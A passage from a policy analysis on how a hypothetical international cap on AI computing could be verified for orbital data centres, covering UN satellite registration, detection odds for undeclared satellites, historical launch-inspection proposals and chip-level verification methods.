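| Capacity | At most 8,000 chips, if they are H100s | Between 0 and 40 chips | Between 0 and 40 chips |
| Control | Operator and State of registry | Known for the satellite, perhaps not for the computers | Probably the launching country |
| Use | Only what the state declared | "Communications" | Unknown |
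| Breach of the Registration Convention? | No | No | Probably, after a long enough delay |

### The declared constellation

If the operator is American, the public record begins with its application to the FCC. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, a commentary for the Secure World Foundation, Christensen and Shi (2026) find that the applications for orbital data centres contain little technical detail about design and operation. The FCC does ask about orbits. In one filing, SpaceX had to address how accurately its satellites would hold their orbits and how easily others could track them.

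The FCC could in theory ask about chips too, but it has taken a narrow view of its job. When it approved Starmind, it ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. It would presumably say the same about an international cap on computing unless Congress gave it the task. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department proposed a voluntary certificate for new kinds of space activity, including orbital data centres. Because it is voluntary, a company with something to hide wouldn't need to apply.

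A licence also doesn't show that anything is in orbit. EconoTimes notes that the Starmind order doesn't establish that any of the satellites is operating. A better public source on deployment has been available since January 2026. ITU's *New online resources related to non-geostationary satellite systems subject to Resolution 8* (2026) announces Argus, a website that shows how far operators have deployed their constellations, based on what governments report to the ITU. A verifier could compare that figure with the declared 200 satellites and with the trackers' own count. If the trackers found 230, the state would need to explain the additional 30.

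The UN registration would add little if the United States filed it, since all 200 entries would probably have the same function code. Other governments disclose more. ufsn.dk's *DISCO-2* (2026), an entry in Denmark's national register, covers a small satellite built by students. It lists the operator's address and company number, a description of the mission, and a predicted re-entry into the atmosphere in 2033. Denmark made the entry 106 days after launch. A similar entry for a data centre would identify the operator and the purpose, but not the number of chips.

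Once the constellation is working, the verifier can check its capacity from the panels. Two hundred satellites at 40 chips each makes 8,000, which is under the cap of 10,000. This doesn't prove compliance, because it assumes that the chips are H100s. With chips that do five times as much work per watt, the same satellites could hold the equivalent of up to 40,000 H100s, four times the cap, and would look no different.

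The chip type in one satellite might not match the type in the others. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) records that SpaceX plans different hardware versions for different groups of orbits. A declaration would have to list chips by version, and a verifier would have to know each satellite's version.

Nothing available to the verifier would show what the chips were running. A state could train a new model on them while declaring that they only answered customers' questions. Even so, this is the easiest of the three facilities to deal with, because the verifier has specific claims to test and a named company and government to question.

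### The communications satellite

This satellite's paperwork is complete. Its operator has a radio licence, its government has filed with the ITU, and the UN Register lists its name, orbit and function. Trackers find it in its registered orbit. An analyst who compared every record with every observation would find no mismatch and therefore no reason to investigate further.

Real satellites already have entries like this. In October 2017 the United States reported new satellites belonging to Iridium, a satellite-phone company. The United Nations' *Registration data on space launches by the United States of America* describes their function with the standard American phrase about practical applications. The satellites also carry receivers for Aireon, a separate company that tracks aircraft. The description is true, and nobody was hiding the receivers, since Aireon advertises its service, but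 a reader couldn't learn from the entry that they exist.

The same entries list the satellites at about 620 to 640 kilometres, but the satellites later climbed to about 780. Trackers could correct the listed altitude because anyone with a good radar can measure an orbit, but they can't correct a description of a satellite's function this way.

The Convention requires one "general function" and has no rule for a satellite that does two jobs, so it doesn't settle when "communications" would become false. With 20 chips drawing perhaps half the power, a government could defend the entry fairly easily. If computing took 90% of the power, the word would be hard to justify. The American phrase would still be true even if the satellite did nothing but compute.

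Detailed entries like Denmark's are preferable partly because they make omissions easier to challenge. If a government describes a satellite's mission in detail but leaves out a rack of AI chips, others can reasonably accuse it of misleading them. They would have little basis for that accusation if the entry were vague.

So the state has complied with the Registration Convention. It has broken the imagined agreement, because it didn't declare a satellite with more than ten chips, but proving this would take evidence about the inside of the satellite. The panel area is consistent with anything from no chips to 40. Warm radiators don't prove that there are chips on board, since radio equipment also produces heat. Even a leaked photograph of the electronics might not be enough, because communications satellites normally carry processors to route their traffic.

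The government may not know about the chips, particularly if they are a hosted payload belonging to someone else, so its denial could be sincere. The state would still be responsible under the Outer Space Treaty for what its company did.

For these reasons the communications satellite is the hardest of the three cases. A verifier can test the claims made about the declared constellation, and the unregistered satellite at least has a gap in its record. The communications satellite has a complete record and lacks only a declaration that the verifier doesn't know to expect.

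### The unregistered satellite

A verifier can still find most of what a missing UN Register entry would have contained, because other people publish it. For Starcloud-1, the online catalogue page *Spacecraft information* lists the launch site, owner, status and full orbit, including orbital details the UN doesn't ask for, so anyone can find the satellite without the Register.

The catalogue page lists the owner only as "United States", doesn't mention the H100, and dates the launch to 1 November 2025, a day earlier than other sources.

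Matching a name to an object can also take a while. SatNOGS's *Suggested Edit for Satellite* (2026) shows that a volunteer matched Starcloud-1 to a catalogued object using ten observations over 36 hours. The volunteer submitted the match on 17 February 2026, more than three months after launch, and a reviewer approved it two days later. Starcloud wanted publicity for its satellite, and an owner who didn't would presumably be slower to help identify it.

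Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, goes further, writing that many satellites remain uncatalogued, especially secret military ones. He gives no number, and governments with large radars probably know about some of these satellites.

A verifier would therefore very likely know that the unregistered satellite existed, where it was and which country's rocket had carried it, but no state would have accepted responsibility for it. The missing registration might also seem to be evidence of a violation, since a government breaking the agreement would have a motive not to register the satellite, but the strength of that evidence still needs to be assessed.

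### How much a missing registration proves

Suppose that one of 10,000 satellites is forbidden and unregistered, and that 15% of the others are also unregistered, the share UNOOSA recently reported for everything ever launched. About 1,500 ordinary satellites would then be missing from the Register along with the forbidden one, so an analyst who picked a missing satellite at random would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of picking the forbidden one.

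If only 1% of ordinary satellites were unregistered, there would be about 100 of them, and the chance that a given unregistered satellite was the undeclared computing facility would rise to 1 in 101. That is still far from proof, but an agency could realistically investigate 101 satellites.

In general, let *f* be the share of all satellites that are forbidden, *m* the share of forbidden satellites that are unregistered, and *u* the share of ordinary satellites that are unregistered. The probability that an unregistered satellite is forbidden is:

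P = *fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)*u*)

With *f* at one in 10,000 and *m* at 100%, the result depends heavily on how careful everyone else is:

| Ordinary satellites unregistered | Chance that an unregistered satellite is forbidden |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1 in 1,501 |
| 5% | 1 in 501 |
| 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11 |

There are now about 17,000 working satellites. If 15% of them are unregistered, about 2,550 would be suspects. At one inquiry every working day, checking them all would take ten years.

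The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, because the agreement doesn't exist and so there is no data on violations. If one satellite in 1,000 were forbidden, the chance at today's rate of registration would be 1 in 151. That is ten times higher, which would help the verifier, but it would also mean that more satellites were violating the agreement.

**The assumption that a cheat never registers** is the weakest one, because governments have often registered secret satellites under a stock description. If half of forbidden satellites were registered, the chance that an unregistered satellite is forbidden would fall to about 1 in 3,000. If cheats registered exactly as often as everyone else, it would be 1 in 10,000, and the analyst would learn nothing from a missing entry. If every forbidden satellite were properly registered, like the communications satellite, none would be among the unregistered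 satellites the analyst was searching.

Waiting would help, because some of the missing registrations are just late. UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) lists submissions from Italy, China and Japan, among others, as still in process. An analyst who ignored every satellite younger than two years might cut the unregistered share of ordinary satellites from 15% to perhaps 5%. But a training run could be over long before the two years were up.

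The calculation also treats all countries alike, although their registration rates differ. If a government normally registers 99.9% of its satellites, a missing one would be a serious anomaly, with a 1 in 11 chance of being forbidden on the same assumptions. A missing entry is no evidence of a forbidden satellite when the government never registers anything. Missing entries are therefore most informative for countries with the best registration records, which may not be the countries a verifier is most worried about.

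Sensors could provide stronger evidence than the Register. Suppose that every forbidden satellite had large panels and radiators with few antennas, and that only 1% of ordinary satellites did (another invented figure). A satellite with that appearance would then have a 1 in 101 chance of being forbidden, the same chance an unregistered satellite would have if the Register were missing only 1% of ordinary satellites. If the satellite were also unregistered, with today's 15% missing, the chance would rise to 1 in 16, because only 15 ordinary satellites would share both signs. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent. The combination would be weaker evidence if experimental satellites tended both to look odd and to go unregistered.

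### Is a complete register necessary?

One could argue that those discouraging odds don't matter. Computing on a scale worth limiting needs a lot of power, and therefore large solar panels, and large objects in orbit are rare and easy to see. On this view, a verifier can ignore small unregistered satellites and watch only the few large facilities.

Marcy calculates that a 5-gigawatt facility would need about 15 square kilometres of panels, a square nearly 4 kilometres on each side. From the ground it would look almost as wide as the Moon and shine several times brighter than Venus, so people would notice it even if the government responsible had not registered it.

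Few computing satellites are in orbit so far, too. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) counted 13 at the end of July 2026, out of well over a million planned. Twelve were from ADA Space and one was from Starcloud. An analyst could follow 13 satellites from press reports. But even this short list was out of date, because it showed none for the Tiansuan project after Reuters had reported a launch.

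The plans, however, are for many satellites, not one giant structure. To estimate brightness, Marcy compares the 15 square kilometres with the 105 square metres of panel on a current Starlink satellite, a ratio of about 140,000. This also means that about 140,000 satellites of Starlink's size could supply the same 5 gigawatts, and each would normally be just too faint to see with the naked eye.

Spreading 5 gigawatts of computing across 140,000 satellites wouldn't make it hard to notice, since that is eight times as many satellites as are working today. But the argument that computing in space would be too large to hide fails at lower limits. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts, a five-hundredth of Marcy's figure, and 250 satellites with 100 square metres of panel each could supply that if all their power went to computing.

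A broadband fleet of 5,000 similar satellites, which is smaller than Starlink, would have 15,000 H100s if each satellite carried three. That is 50% more than the cap allows. The chips would use about 3 of the 41 kilowatts that each satellite generates. An observer who didn't know whether the panels were 25% or 30% efficient would be uncertain of that output by nearly 7 kilowatts, more than twice what the chips need.

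The upper limit from panel area would be useless here too. It comes to 200,000 chips for the whole fleet, 20 times the cap, and would be the same with no chips on board. Every large broadband operator would be a possible violator, and the verifier couldn't clear any of them or show that one was guilty.

The fleet also shows a flaw in the imagined agreement. No satellite in it has more than ten chips, so the state wouldn't have to declare any of them, even though together they break the cap. To close this legal gap, the duty to declare would have to apply to everything an operator flies, counted together, though the problem of evidence would remain.

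How soon this matters depends on how many satellites companies launch. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most from SpaceX, citing limits on launches, cooling and the life of chips in orbit. The FCC didn't require SpaceX to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to build the system. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the application, but the concern about launches is reasonable. US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, and it has reached orbit only twice.

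The argument from size would work for a pilot fleet of a few hundred satellites, because a verifier could photograph each one. But the limits on approved launches don't guarantee a small fleet. If each Starship carried 60 satellites, roughly what SpaceX has proposed for its next broadband models, 145 launches a year until the 2040 deadline would put up about 120,000. Starmind satellites may be bulkier, so fewer would fit on each launch, but more launches could also be approved.

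Christensen and Shi list four American projects with at least 20,000 satellites each, and most of the planned fleets would use similar orbits. If even one of these projects is built at full size, computing satellites will no longer be few. Large ones might remain easy to see, but a verifier would have to pick out the one that differed from thousands of others, and the difference could be in its chips.

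Spreading chips thinly limits what an operator can do with them. Satellites with three chips each can answer customers' questions independently, but they would need very fast links to train a large model together. Spreading chips out would therefore weaken a cap on large training runs less than a cap on total capacity, and under a training cap, size would better indicate which facilities needed watching.

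## Proposals to add what the treaties lack

The communications satellite with 20 undeclared chips was the hardest of the three imaginary facilities to catch, because nothing visible from outside proved that the chips were there. Since 1957, before there were any satellites, governments have argued about how to check what is inside a spacecraft. They were worried about weapons and rejected nearly every proposal. Some of those proposals would work better for computers than for weapons, because an inspector can count chips, whereas almost any satellite could serve as a weapon by ramming another.

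### Fuller declarations

The easiest reform is to ask governments to report more to the UN Register. The Registration Convention already lets them volunteer extra information, so a government could include a satellite's computing capacity without any change to the treaty. A useful entry would give the number and model of the chips, the power available to them, the speed of the links to other satellites, and whether the operator trains AI models or only runs them.

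*Some Considerations on How to Improve the UN Register* (Chernykh, 2023) proposes adding a "constellation" column and filter to UNOOSA's online index, so that anyone could find all the satellites in one network. Chernykh's main concern was collisions, but the column would also help with a cap that counts everything an operator flies together. UNOOSA might not have to wait for governments to submit the information. Its index already includes details from news reports and other open sources, in green type and square brackets to distinguish them from what states have submitted. It could in principle add a company's published chip figures the same way, though a government that disliked the figures would probably object.

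A fixed deadline would help too, and some space agencies already work to one. Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues report in *The need to improve registration practices* (2024) that Russian operators must send their details within five days of launch, after which the Russian space agency has seven days to register the satellite. ESA's policy is to notify the UN within a month of a launch or of any permanent change in what a spacecraft does. If every government had followed ESA's rule, ADA Space's upload of a language model to satellites already in orbit would arguably have required a new report. But ESA had registered only 77 objects by June 2024, compared with 9,621 for the United States, so prompt reporting is much easier for ESA.

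Asking for more information could make late entries even later. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that operators of small satellites may need weeks or months to work out which object in a swarm is theirs. But the details of the computer needn't add to the delay, because the operator knows long before launch which chips it bought. It could declare them then and add the orbit later. UNOOSA's planned online portal would also spare its staff from typing diplomatic notes into a database.

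In 2022, the chair of a COPUOS working group suggested that a state registering a large constellation give the basic information once, with the first satellite, and refer back to it in later entries. This would make the later entries much shorter for a system like Starmind. However, the operator would have to file new details for each new version of the hardware, or the Register would list the first satellite's chips for all the others.

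None of this gives a careless government a reason to comply. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues recommend that states let a foreign satellite company sell its services in their market only if the right state has registered its satellites. That would put pressure on a broadband company, which needs customers in many countries, but much less on a government or laboratory that trains its own models in orbit and sells nothing abroad.

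### Inspecting payloads before launch

More detailed registration forms would still depend on governments to report honestly. The obvious time to check a satellite is before launch, while inspectors can still open it. According to the U.S. Department of State, in early 1957 the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects, and that August the Western powers included an inspection system for outer space in a plan for partial disarmament. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and was about to launch Sputnik, didn't accept.

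Within five years the Americans also had doubts. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified files to describe a secret committee that advised President Kennedy in 1962. Defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about America's spy satellites, which belonged to an agency the government didn't acknowledge until 1992. The committee also doubted that inspectors could detect a small warhead, and it unanimously opposed any ban on weapons in space. Kennedy rejected the advice and asked whether American sensors could verify a ban instead. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat privately told an American official that his government had also been "very wary" of inspection. The two governments then agreed, without providing for inspectors, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

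The secret agency was the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). A declassified NRO paper discusses a State Department idea to offer the Soviet Union inspections "adequate to demonstrate" that American spacecraft carried no nuclear weapons. The NRO was particularly concerned about that phrase, presumably because an inspection thorough enough to rule out a bomb would also have revealed a spy satellite's contents.

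By 1987 the two sides had reversed positions. That March the Soviet delegate to the Geneva disarmament conference proposed international inspection of every object launched into space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches*. The Soviet Union's *Establishment of an International System of Verification of the Non-Deployment of Weapons* (1988) gave the details. An International Space Inspectorate would keep permanent teams at all launch sites and check each payload before it was mounted on the rocket. Inspectors could also visit agreed factories, laboratories and storage sites.

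The plan had a procedure for suspected secret launches:

1. A state gives the Inspectorate the evidence behind its suspicion.
2. The Inspectorate forwards the request to the accused state within 24 hours.
3. The accused state answers by a deadline, which the Soviet paper left blank for negotiation.
4. If the first state finds the answer insufficient, it can ask the Inspectorate to order an inspection of the launch site and the area where parts of the rocket fell.
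5. The accused state replies within 24 hours and must let the inspectors in without delay.

The present space treaties have nothing like this. American officials nevertheless doubted that the Soviet government was serious. Thomas Barthelemy, an American delegate, objected that the plan did little about missiles, and asked for some openness about the Soviet space programme first. Western delegates thought the real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Their suspicion was reasonable, because inspectors at launch sites would have stopped American interceptors from reaching orbit without restricting Soviet missiles. The conference never agreed on a ban on space weapons, so there was no rule for the proposed inspectors to enforce.

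Inspectors looking for chips would have an easier job. They could open the satellite, count the processors, note the model and serial numbers, and compare the total with the declaration. This would catch the communications satellite with 20 hidden chips. It would also identify the chip model, which outside sensors can't do.

The obvious objection is cost. Under the FCC's deadlines, SpaceX could leave 500,000 Starmind satellites for the last two years, or about 685 a day, and nobody is going to open them all. But inspectors could pick satellites at random. If a share *p* of the satellites contain undeclared chips and inspectors open *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

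1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of the 5,000 satellites in the broadband fleet had three hidden chips, an inspector would find some in the first satellite they opened. If the operator instead put 40 chips into each of 250 satellites, 5% of the fleet would carry them, and 60 random inspections would have about a 95% chance of finding one. If those 250 satellites belonged to a fleet of a million, a 95% chance would take about 12,000 inspections. An agency with a few hundred inspectors could do that over several years.

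Random checks work only if the operator can't predict which satellites the inspectors will choose and can't swap a satellite after it is inspected. The inspectors would therefore have to seal each satellite they inspect or stay with it until launch. They would also need access to every launch site. The checks would tell them what a satellite was capable of computing, but not what it would be used for in orbit.

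Porteous also proposes inspection in orbit. States would agree on minimum distances and safe approach paths, with separate rules for satellites whose owners don't cooperate. The US military planned a similar system in the 1960s, Program 922, which might have carried detectors for nuclear material, but the military cut its funding before it flew. Porteous writes that the technical obstacles of that era no longer exist. That seems too optimistic even for detecting warheads, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector 100 metres away receives a ten-thousandth of what it would receive at one metre. For computing, the main benefit would be better pictures of panels and radiators, taken with less risk of a collision or a diplomatic dispute.

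### An international monitoring agency

Countries without good sensors have to take other governments' word for what is in orbit. The French government (1978) tried to solve a similar problem, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could check arms agreements, by proposing an international satellite monitoring agency within the UN. The agency would develop in three stages, first analysing images supplied by the countries that had satellites, then receiving data directly from those satellites through its own ground stations, and finally operating its own satellites.

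The agency could have monitored compliance with an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed, and it would have needed a state's consent to investigate that state. The Security Council could also have ordered an investigation, but either superpower could have vetoed it.

Most governments liked the idea. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) records that the General Assembly voted 121 to none to study it, with the United States and the Soviet bloc abstaining. When 38 governments sent their views the following year, only the United States and Cuba disapproved. The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that members would struggle to agree on decisions and on who could see the data, that the agency would cost too much, and that analysts often need information from many other sources to interpret an image. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that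 wasn't tied to actual disarmament.

In the United Nations' *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency*, UN experts found nothing in international law to prevent the plan. In 1982 the General Assembly voted by 126 to 9, with 11 abstentions, to ask for a report on how to set the agency up. This time the Soviet Union voted against and the United States abstained again, and the large majority was of little use without them because they had the satellites. The Secretary-General reported in 1983 that the Assembly would have to choose a legal framework, but Dorn found that it hadn't formally considered the idea since.

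The American point about interpretation has held up well, as the dispute over Cosmos 2553 shows.

The French agency would have watched the ground and could have photographed rocket factories and launch sites, but the plan didn't include photographing other satellites. Canada studied that possibility in the 1980s under the name PAXSAT. *PAXSAT* (Dorn, 1987) describes two designs. PAXSAT A would use visible, infrared and radar sensors to look for weapons in orbit, and PAXSAT B would count tanks and other equipment on the ground. The study concluded that countries other than the superpowers could build such satellites, and that PAXSAT A could identify a satellite's type "with considerable certainty".

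Critics asked why anyone should build a satellite to verify a ban on space weapons that didn't exist. Dorn replied that the means of detecting weapons had to develop as fast as the weapons, and that easier verification might speed up the negotiations. His reply was reasonable, but states never agreed to the ban. In *Canada and space security diplomacy* (Hill Times, 2018), the former Canadian diplomat Paul Meyer describes how Canada later withdrew from the subject.

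An agency would now cost much less to start. Hashimoto (1994) suggested reviving the French idea with civil satellites as well as military ones, and companies have since begun to sell radar tracks and photographs of other satellites. A small office with good analysts could buy this data and publish its own estimates of how many chips a satellite could power, but it could not tell what the chips were used for. Governments could stop companies from selling to the office, so it would be safer with suppliers in several countries.

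### Checking what the chips do

Research on AI verification deals mostly with data centres on the ground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches. These include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure.

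**A chip inventory** would track each top-end chip from the factory to where it operates. This is practical because very few companies can make such chips. However, the inventory would have to include China's manufacturers, and it would miss chips sold before it began.

**Signed records** would show what the chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit described the basic method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and later proposals build on it:

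1. At intervals during training, the chip records a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change.
2. The developer keeps copies of the model from those moments, along with the training data.
3. An inspector picks a few intervals at random and checks that the copies match the fingerprints.
4. The inspector reruns the training from one copy on trusted chips, and sees whether the result comes very close to the next copy.

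Much of this would work from orbit, because the inspector can do the rerun on the ground. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second radio link could send down in about two minutes. Radiation in space causes more errors in chips, so an honest operator's results might differ more from the rerun than they would on Earth. Inspectors would have to allow for those errors without accepting differences so large that a dishonest operator could pass.

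**Inspection of data centres** is the hardest proposal to apply in space. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published a draft treaty that would gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared sites under international monitoring. A satellite with 40 H100s would exceed that limit, but no inspector could visit it.

### What would survive in orbit

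A digital signature proves that someone used a particular secret key, but not that the chip holding the key is intact or that nobody is producing false records with a copy of the key. Inspectors can return to check the seals on hardware on the ground, but not on hardware in orbit.

However, the owner can't easily reach the machine either. Copying a well-protected key generally takes tools and direct access to the chip, and after launch the owner's staff are hundreds of kilometres away. So if inspectors examine a satellite before launch, record its keys and watch it until the rocket leaves, they can trust its signatures more than those of a data centre that the owner's engineers enter every day. Trackers would probably notice if another spacecraft docked with it later. The remaining danger is an attack by radio, so the chip would have to reject any update that could change its monitoring software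 or reveal its keys.

James Petrie and colleagues proposed a suitable design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A separate secure processor would monitor the AI chip, and both would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Such an enclosure could erase the keys if anyone opened it.

| Check | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Inspectors can recount | They count once, before launch, but the chips then stay put |
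| Signed records | Visits confirm that the hardware is intact | Trustworthy only if inspectors saw the hardware before launch |
| Attached monitoring devices | Staff can repair them | A broken one stays broken |
| Visits to the machine | Yes | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, because the staff are on Earth |

Nobody from another country inspected Starcloud-1 or the first Three-Body satellites before launch, and nobody can fit new hardware to them, so their signatures would be little more reliable than their owners' word. Satellites in low orbit often last only about five years, so an agreement might exempt those now in orbit and wait for them to come down.

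Monitoring failures would be harder to manage in orbit. If a monitored data centre on the ground stops sending records, an inspector can visit. If a satellite stops, it would be hard to tell whether a cosmic ray damaged the monitor or the operator disabled it. With a million satellites, a 1% failure rate would leave 10,000 not reporting at any time. The agreement would need a default rule, such as requiring chips to stop working when their monitors do. Operators would dislike this, since a cheap broken part could shut down an expensive satellite.

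Signed replies could also confirm which satellite a chip is on. A ground station would send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. For a satellite 550 kilometres overhead, the signal takes about 3.7 milliseconds to go up and back. If the satellite were secretly relaying the number to a chip on the ground, the signal would make the round trip twice, taking at least 7.3 milliseconds. The chip would have to sign very quickly for the test to work.

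Even perfect records cover only the chips that produce them. A hidden chip signs nothing, so this method can't replace an inspection before launch.

### The "digital flag state"

Operators might accept monitoring more readily if they got something in return. Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the American space company Aetherflux, suggests such a trade in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). He worries about a bank whose data is on an orbiting server that passes over dozens of countries every 90 minutes. The bank's lawyers can't be sure whether the data has legally been exported to any of them.

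Yaffe borrows a rule from shipping, that a ship on the high seas follows the law of the country whose flag it flies. Regulators would treat an American-licensed satellite as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down. To qualify, an operator would have to prove that its hardware is isolated and that nobody has tampered with it. The proof would come from "cryptographic attestation", in which the chip signs a statement about its own condition and software.

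The trade is a good model for a verification agreement, but the proof he asks for would be of limited use to one. It would show that outsiders couldn't get into the machine, but not what the owner was running on it. He also doesn't say who would check the proof. If only the American government did, China would have no more reason for trust than it has now. An agreement could keep the trade but give an operator legal certainty about its data only if it also sent signed records of its training runs to an international body.

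Yaffe's company would benefit from the rule. Other governments might not accept it. The European Union, for example, is unlikely to stop applying its privacy law to Europeans' data just because the servers are in orbit. The comparison with shipping also raises a problem, because many shipowners register in countries with light regulation. Satellite companies could try something similar, although only a launching State can register a satellite.

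### Turning a proposal into a rule

States could adopt these ideas in four ways, depending on how firmly they want to be bound.

**Voluntary practice** needs no negotiation. A government can put chip numbers in the "additional voluntary information" part of UNOOSA's form and can stop whenever it likes. This would suit a government that wanted to set an example or embarrass a rival that disclosed less.

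**A General Assembly resolution** could recommend a standard field for computing in registrations, as resolution 62/101 did for other details in 2007. The resolution would need only a majority vote, but it would not be binding. Such recommendations can eventually become duties, but registration took 15 years to go from a request to a treaty in force, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

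**An amendment** would be binding, but only on the states that accept it. Under Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty, an amendment takes effect for the states that have accepted it once they make up a majority of the parties, and for any other party when it accepts. The treaty had 115 parties in June 2024, so an amendment would need 58 acceptances. The Registration Convention has the same rule and would need 39, based on the 77 parties that Chernykh counted in 2023. A large group of states with no satellites could therefore pass an amendment that never bound the United States or China. If those two countries wanted an amendment, they would have to wait for dozens of others to accept it before it applied even to them.

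**A separate agreement** avoids that delay. Two or three governments could sign one, appoint their own inspectors, set up a private forum for complaints, and take basic data from the UN Register. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked this way. Such an agreement is probably the only practical way to arrange inspections before launch, since most parties to the space treaties have no launch sites to inspect.

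### Secrecy and outsiders

Military secrecy has been the most persistent objection since Kennedy's committee raised it. Porteous argues that it has weakened because the United States now openly admits that it has spy satellites, but the contents of those satellites are as secret as ever. States would sign an agreement more readily if it exempted military satellites, but they could also evade it much more easily.

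One compromise is to let inspectors count objects without fully seeing them. Under New START, the host could cover a missile's warheads before inspectors counted them. Covers would be less useful for chips, which have no distinctive size or shape, so inspectors might ask the host to run the satellite at full load and measure how much power each covered box drew. A box drawing 50 watts can't be running an H100 near full speed. This is only a partial solution, because an operator could limit the power during the test and raise it in orbit.

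Trade secrets pose a milder version of the same problem. The United States already sends monitors to foreign launch sites to stop local staff from seeing American satellites. An inspection agreement would require it to let some foreigners see them. International inspectors visit chemical plants and nuclear facilities under confidentiality rules, so companies could probably accept inspections, but they would want a say in who the inspectors were.

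States that stay outside an agreement could undermine it by hosting companies that want to avoid it. Those companies would still need a rocket, though, and they would have trouble getting a data centre into orbit if the main launching countries, including China, refused to launch any satellite that hadn't passed an inspection. A launching country that stayed out would be a much bigger problem.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed any of these measures for computers in orbit. In July, speakers at a Secure World Foundation panel called on governments to update their rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Space Experts Call for Government Action as Space Data Centers Emerge* (2026). The clearest official position since then is that of the United States, which favours building orbital data centres. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* quotes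 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, presenting Starmind and its competitors as a way to extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence", his government's term for AI. A government that thinks it is ahead has little reason to offer inspections. But between 1957 and 1987 both superpowers reversed their positions on inspecting launches, so the American position could change too.
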